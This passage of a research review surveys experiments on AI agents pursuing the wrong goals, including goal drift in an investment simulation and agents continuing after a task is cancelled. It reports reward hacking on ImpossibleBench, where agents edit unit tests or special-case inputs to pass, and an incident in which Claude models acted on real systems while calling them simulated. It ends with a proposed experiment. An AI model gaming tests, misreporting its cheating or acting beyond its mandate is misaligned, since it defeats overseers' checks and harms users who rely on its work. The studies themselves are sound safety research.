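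The researchers asked the agents which numbers mattered, and in which direction, before the change and again at the end. The two answers were identical in 36.3% of episodes, with rates of 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna, 21.9% for GPT-6 Sol and 12.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of these agents may have realised that something was wrong without knowing what. Others had never identified the numbers that changed, so they had no correct belief to revise.

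One GPT-6 Sol episode is a clearer example of a failure to infer. The agent correctly updated its list of the numbers that mattered, and it ran experiments that varied only the number whose effect had been reversed. Those experiments were enough to reveal the reversal, but the agent still reported the old direction. Making agents run more experiments didn't improve their decisions on average, much as a higher turn limit didn't help Astra in LongChang.

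Agents also often ignore evidence in ordinary failures. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model read 95 failed runs by older multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the agents' mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures probably exaggerate how often agents ignore evidence, because agents that act on it are more likely to succeed and the sample includes only failures.

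### Holding to the stated world

An agent can also miss that its surroundings are more ordinary than its prompt claims. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests. The prompts described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the real world. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the model kept calling its surroundings simulated and explained away signs that they weren't. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised it as real about 1% of the time. The comparison is a little uneven because Anthropic asked the copies directly, but the model evidently could read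 the evidence correctly. Its error was the opposite of reversion, because it held to the world in its prompt when the default world was the true one. A failure to notice doesn't fully explain its behaviour. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs of reality, the model wrote more often that its surroundings might be real, but it mostly carried on until a message stated outright that they were. Anthropic first attributed the incidents to a mistaken belief, but now attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness.

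## What agents pursue when the usual means stop working

The best-known evidence about what agents pursue in a changed world comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then moved the coin. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

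The reward was correct, but during training an agent that aimed for the end of the level earned as much as one that aimed for the coin. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this work to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. An agent that fell into the first pit wouldn't meet the formal definition of goal misgeneralisation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), because it would also have lost its abilities.

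*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks whether an agent has lost its abilities, using a maze where a mouse needs keys to open chests. The mouse can reach at most three chests on the test levels, so if it carries more than three keys, it has some it can't use. Such a mouse must still be good at finding keys, so a simple loss of ability is unlikely to explain its behavior.

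Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, found something similar in the language model Gopher. Their prompt contained ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for before answering. Gopher did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

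The ten examples fit the rules "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask at least one question" equally well. Gopher seems to have learned the second. This may not count as a goal, because Gopher went on to answer and the question only wasted a little time. Gopher may instead have mistaken 6 for an unknown, in which case it misread the expression rather than the aim.

In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they swapped the expert for one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it, although it could observe that it was losing reward. The agent was therefore pursuing neither the right order nor the reward.

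### A key with no door

In 2026, Arghal and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent goes on using a means it no longer needs. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, which saw a maze as a grid of text symbols and moved one square at a time towards a goal. In the first maze, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key. In the second, there was no door, so the key was useless. The third had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and a copy of this maze without the key served as a control. These are Arghal and colleagues' results, as percentages:

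| | Locked door | No door | Two routes, key on one | Two routes, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100 | 98.9 | 71.4 | 75.5 |
| Runs in which the agent took the key | 100 | 17.0 | 67.3 | – |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7 | 97.2 | 76.0 | 74.3 |

Without the door, only 2.8% of the agent's moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. These figures don't establish a strong attraction to the key. Even if all the non-optimal moves occurred in the runs where the agent took the key, they would make up only about a sixth of the moves in those runs. The 75% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, since a random wrong move will often lead towards the key.

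The two-route maze has a similar problem. The agent took the route with the key in 67.3% of about 100 runs, which is clearly more than half, but it may have preferred that route for some other reason. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often it took that route without the key there. They report that paired runs with and without the key overlapped by only 65.6% on average, and they attribute the difference to the key. But the model chooses its moves partly at random, so two runs through the same maze would differ somewhat anyway. The agent succeeded in about four fewer runs with the key, which could easily be chance.

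An agent that valued keys for their own sake would probably have fetched the useless key more than 17% of the time. The tested agent usually took the key when this required no extra effort, usually left it when fetching it presumably meant a detour, and nearly always reached the goal. This fits a weak tendency to take the key better than it fits a rival goal.

The prompt may have drawn the agents to the key. Arghal and colleagues used the same instructions in all of these mazes. The instructions explain what keys do, stress that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door, and give an example maze with both. Before every move, a status line also tells the agent whether it is carrying a key. An agent that reads "no" on every turn might treat this as a problem to fix, although the prompt also asks it to use as few steps as possible.

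Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model pursued the key out of a habit from familiar games, where picking up a key usually means progress. One test would be to replace the key with an object that has no such associations and keep the instructions the same. Removing the instructions about keys would test the effect of the wording. The model might also have ignored the key if it had reasoned more. It ran at its lowest reasoning setting because at higher settings it failed to finish reasoning about the larger mazes.

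A wrong move can also be sensible if the agent is mistaken about the maze. To check this in ordinary mazes, Arghal and colleagues trained small programs called probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because one or two of the four possible moves are usually right in any maze. Still, probes let researchers check an agent's beliefs without asking it questions that might influence it.

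### Goals that outlast their purpose

*Technical Report*, the 2025 study of goal drift by Arike and colleagues, tests whether agents drop a temporary goal once they have achieved it. The agent manages investments for a fictional firm, and its main goal is to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in. As a step towards that goal, it must first pursue profit until the fund meets a target. It then has to notice that the fund has met the target, buy low-emission stocks and sell high-emission ones.

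Arike and colleagues measured failure in two ways. First, they compared the share of available money the agent put into low-emission stocks with the share it put in when it had only the main goal from the start. If the share was 80% with only the main goal and 60% in the test, the drift score was 0.2. Second, they measured how much of the final portfolio was still in the old, profitable stocks, again relative to an agent that had only the main goal.

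Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted by the first measure in 240 runs, some with 64 rounds of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. The agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at buying new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought nearly all the right stocks but kept more of the wrong ones the longer the profit phase lasted, although its instructions were to sell them.

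Two further experiments suggest that the agents drifted by copying their earlier replies, which is a simpler explanation than that they came to value profit for its own sake. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with random text, the agents failed more often as the amount of random text grew. Random text contains no profit to value, so these agents were presumably copying the pattern of their earlier replies. This shows that copying can cause drift, but not that it caused the drift in the original runs. The models most prone to copying tended to drift more, but most of these correlations weren't statistically significant.

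*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same simulation, with profit as the main goal. Messages pressing the models to reduce emissions had almost no effect on any of them over 30 rounds. But when the models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

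In a harder version, the newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 rounds on a temporary goal and ten more after it should have switched back. Most of them recognised the main goal and spent new money on it, but failed to sell the old stocks. An unclear prompt may have contributed. In the simpler takeover, GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't say explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held, but not when the prompt made this explicit.

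Menon and colleagues also rewrote the goal in the system prompt after 15 rounds, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old goal. They may have missed the change, or noticed it and given more weight to what they had been doing. To help separate these explanations, the researchers could have asked an identical copy of the agent what its current goal was.

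*Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment that removed the purpose of a task. An agent had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds. When the drawing time was just over the limit, the agent received a message saying that the project had been cancelled, that its work would be deleted that night, and that there was nothing left to do. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro often kept working. Gemini sometimes did so even when the message asked it to end the session.

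Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, this suggests the agents valued faster charts for their own sake, since faster charts no longer led to anything else. But an agent might instead have distrusted the message or thought someone could still use the work. In one run, DeepSeek had at least understood the message. It acknowledged in its reasoning that the work would be deleted, then noted that it was very close to the limit and decided to try one more thing.

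### Valuing things for what they lead to

An agent that values something only as a means should value it according to what it leads to. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this pattern in models' stated preferences. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two situations, then assigned each situation a number, called its utility, so that models tended to choose the situation with the higher utility.

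They then built 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible end states. A starting state s that matters only for what it leads to should have the value

V(s) = P(good | s) × R(good) + P(bad | s) × R(bad)

where P is the probability of each end state and R is its value. Suppose the good end is worth 1 and the bad end 0. A starting state with a 70% chance of the good end should then be worth 0.7, and one with a 20% chance should be worth 0.2. Mazeika and colleagues looked for end values that made this formula fit each model's utilities as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch was much smaller for more capable models.

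A control test replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, and the mismatch stayed high even for capable models. In the example, swapping the probabilities gives predicted values of 0.2 and 0.7, which don't fit a model whose utilities are still 0.7 and 0.2. The good fit in the main test therefore depended on using probabilities that reflect how the states normally lead to outcomes.

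However, this evidence only covers the default world. People tend to write approvingly of things that usually turn out well, such as studying before an exam, and a model could learn to prefer studying without connecting it to the result. A better test would be to tell the model that studying now lowers marks and ask again. The preference should change if it depends only on the marks, but it might not if the model has absorbed the general approval of studying.

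Models' stated preferences also don't always guide their choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility only a little more than 60% of the time.

### Tests that contradict the specification

In most of these experiments, the agent couldn't earn a better score by giving up the intended outcome. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made the score and the intended outcome conflict in programming tasks. Each task has a written specification and a set of unit tests (small automatic checks of the program), altered so that no correct program can pass them all. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value, such as 5 where the specification requires 4. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5 for the same input.

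The standard prompt tells the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it finds a flawed one. An agent that passes every test has either broken the specification or tampered with the tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat. On tasks made from real software bugs, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of one-off tasks and 54% of conflicting ones. On shorter, self-contained problems, it cheated in 2.9% of one-off tasks. Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as writing code that detected the test inputs or made every comparison return equal.

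The conflicting version gives better evidence about goals. An agent that passes a single wrong test might have decided that the specification is mistaken and the test shows what the user wants, in which case it was pursuing the intended outcome as it understood it. That reasoning can't explain how an agent passes two contradictory tests, because a program can't return both 4 and 5 for the same input without cheating.

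GPT-5's behaviour depended heavily on its other options. The harness normally made agents keep submitting solutions and told them which tests had failed. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag the task for a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting software bugs fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. An agent pursuing only its score would have had no reason to give up a chance of passing. GPT-5 seems to have cheated mostly when it had no better way to finish. The option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

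The prompt's wording also affected how often the models cheated. On the shorter conflicting problems, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under the loosest prompt, which told them to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Both rates stayed above 85% when the request to pass the tests was removed, so obedience to that request doesn't fully explain the cheating. Under the strictest prompt, which was the standard one, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 cheated 33% of the time.

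In the newest results, from November 2026, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, ran two open models on 206 of the tasks, using a harness that makes the agent give a reason for its commands and edits. Qwen3-235B cheated in 18 of 197 completed runs and Mistral Large 3 in 31 of 203. These rates aren't comparable with the 2025 ones, because the models and harness differ and having to give reasons may discourage cheating. The two models cheated in 21% of one-off tasks but only 4% of conflicting ones. Some of this difference may come from agents trusting the wrong test, although contradictory tests may also be harder to pass.

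The agent disclosed the cheating in its stated reasons in 44 of the 49 cases. In one, it wrote that it would replace a formula with a table of the expected answers to pass. In three of the other five, it edited a test after only describing the problem, for example by saying that the test expected the wrong value. It may have been trying to give the user a correct set of tests. If so, the benchmark counted an attempt at the intended outcome as cheating.

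Newer frontier models can still cheat a lot on other tasks. In June, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

Even agents that cheat don't simply maximise points. *Why do models task game* includes a version of ImpossibleBench in which the agent writes a program to identify prime numbers, and one of the six tests passes only if the program wrongly classifies 7 as not prime. A correct program gets five sixths of the points if each test earns credit, but nothing if all six must pass. An agent that wanted the most points would cheat under either scheme, but DeepSeek v4 Pro cheated much more when there was no partial credit. When there was some, the amount made no difference, so the agent may have been trying to avoid outright failure.

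DeepSeek sometimes wrote that it wanted to pass just before it cheated. The researchers tested five of these statements by removing each one and regenerating the reasoning from that point. The cheating rate was about 5 percentage points lower on average without the statement, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent's statements about its desires may therefore be weak evidence of why it cheats.

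The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that when models were asked about their own attempts to cheat, they called them wrong less than half the time. They often said the cheating was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. When an experiment puts the score in conflict with the intended outcome, the experimenter therefore has to check both what the agent believes about the world and what it believes the task-giver wants.

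### An experiment that combines the checks

No single study seems to have changed a world's rules, checked the agent's beliefs and set the score against the intended outcome. Learn2Play Bench has strange rules, for example, but a high score is the intended outcome. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises the closest experiment, by Højmark and colleagues (July 2026). They trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what people wanted and what an automatic grader would reward, then made the two conflict. o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its training progressed. The experiment controls the agent's beliefs and separates the score from the intended outcome, but it doesn't make a familiar means stop working.

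An experiment with the tank of water could do all three. An agent looks after a tank of drinking water, which the operator wants to stay liquid. Each hour, the agent must run either a heater or a cooler. In the ordinary world, the heater keeps the water liquid and the cooler freezes it. In the reversed world, the two devices swap effects. In half of the runs, a scoring program gives the agent a point for each hour of liquid water, and in the other half it gives a point for each hour of ice. The prompt states the physics, the scoring rule and what the operator wants.

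This gives four conditions, in which different agents would make these choices:

| Agent | Ordinary, points for liquid | Ordinary, points for ice | Reversed, points for liquid | Reversed, points for ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues liquid water | Heater | Heater | Cooler | Cooler |
| Pursues points | Heater | Cooler | Cooler | Heater |
| Attached to the heater | Heater | Heater | Heater | Heater |
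| Pursues liquid water, believes in ordinary physics | Heater | Heater | Heater | Heater |
| Pursues points, believes in ordinary physics | Heater | Cooler | Heater | Cooler |

Unlike the pill example, this design also includes a conflict between score and outcome in the ordinary world. This matters because a world where heating freezes water is plainly artificial, so an agent may care less about the drinking water there and more about the points. The second column shows how often the agent pursues points when the physics is normal.

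Only the third and fourth agents make the same choices throughout. To tell them apart, the experimenter uses the belief question from the pill example, asking an identical copy of the agent just before each choice which device keeps the water liquid. The experimenter should also ask the copy what earns points and what the operator wants, because an agent that makes ice because it thinks the operator wants ice isn't chasing points. As in the devaluation tests with rats, the experimenter hides the results during the test.

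A real agent won't make the same choice every time, so the main measure is how often it runs each device in each condition. Three variations would help to explain any attachment to the heater:

- **Names.** In half of the runs, the devices are called A and B. If the attachment disappears, it came from associations with the word "heater". The key-and-door study lacked this control.
- **Practice.** Before the test, the agent runs the tank in the ordinary world for either 5 or 50 hours, with points for liquid water. If it sticks to the heater more after 50 hours, it may be copying its own past actions, as the agents in the goal-drift study seem to have done. Giving it another agent's log of the same length would show whether the actions have to be its own.
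- **Priority.** One version of the prompt says that the water matters more than the points, and the other leaves this out. An agent that pursues points only in the second version may have taken the scoring rule as an instruction.

The agent should also be able to message the operator at any time without losing points, because the option to flag a problem made a big difference in ImpossibleBench. An agent that keeps the water liquid and reports that the scoring program rewards ice is clearly pursuing the intended outcome, but one that reports the fault and collects the points anyway is harder to classify.

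The experiment has 32 groups, one for each combination of four conditions, two sets of names, two lengths of practice and two prompts. With 100 runs per group, or 3,200 in total, a difference of 20 percentage points between two groups would usually be detectable.

So far, the agent's goal comes from its prompt. To test for the kind of goal misgeneralisation seen in CoinRun, researchers would have to train a copy of the model in the ordinary world, rewarding it for liquid water without naming a goal. Liquid water, points and a running heater would always occur together in training, just as the coin was always at the end of the level in CoinRun's training. They would then test this copy in the four conditions, with a prompt that gives the physics and the scoring rule but not the operator's goal.

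If the agent ran the heater in all four, the researchers would still have to show that it could have run the cooler instead, by asking it to keep the water liquid in the reversed world. If it then ran the cooler without difficulty, and its copies had known all along which device kept the water liquid, the training would have taught it to run heaters, and neither ignorance nor inability could explain its choice.
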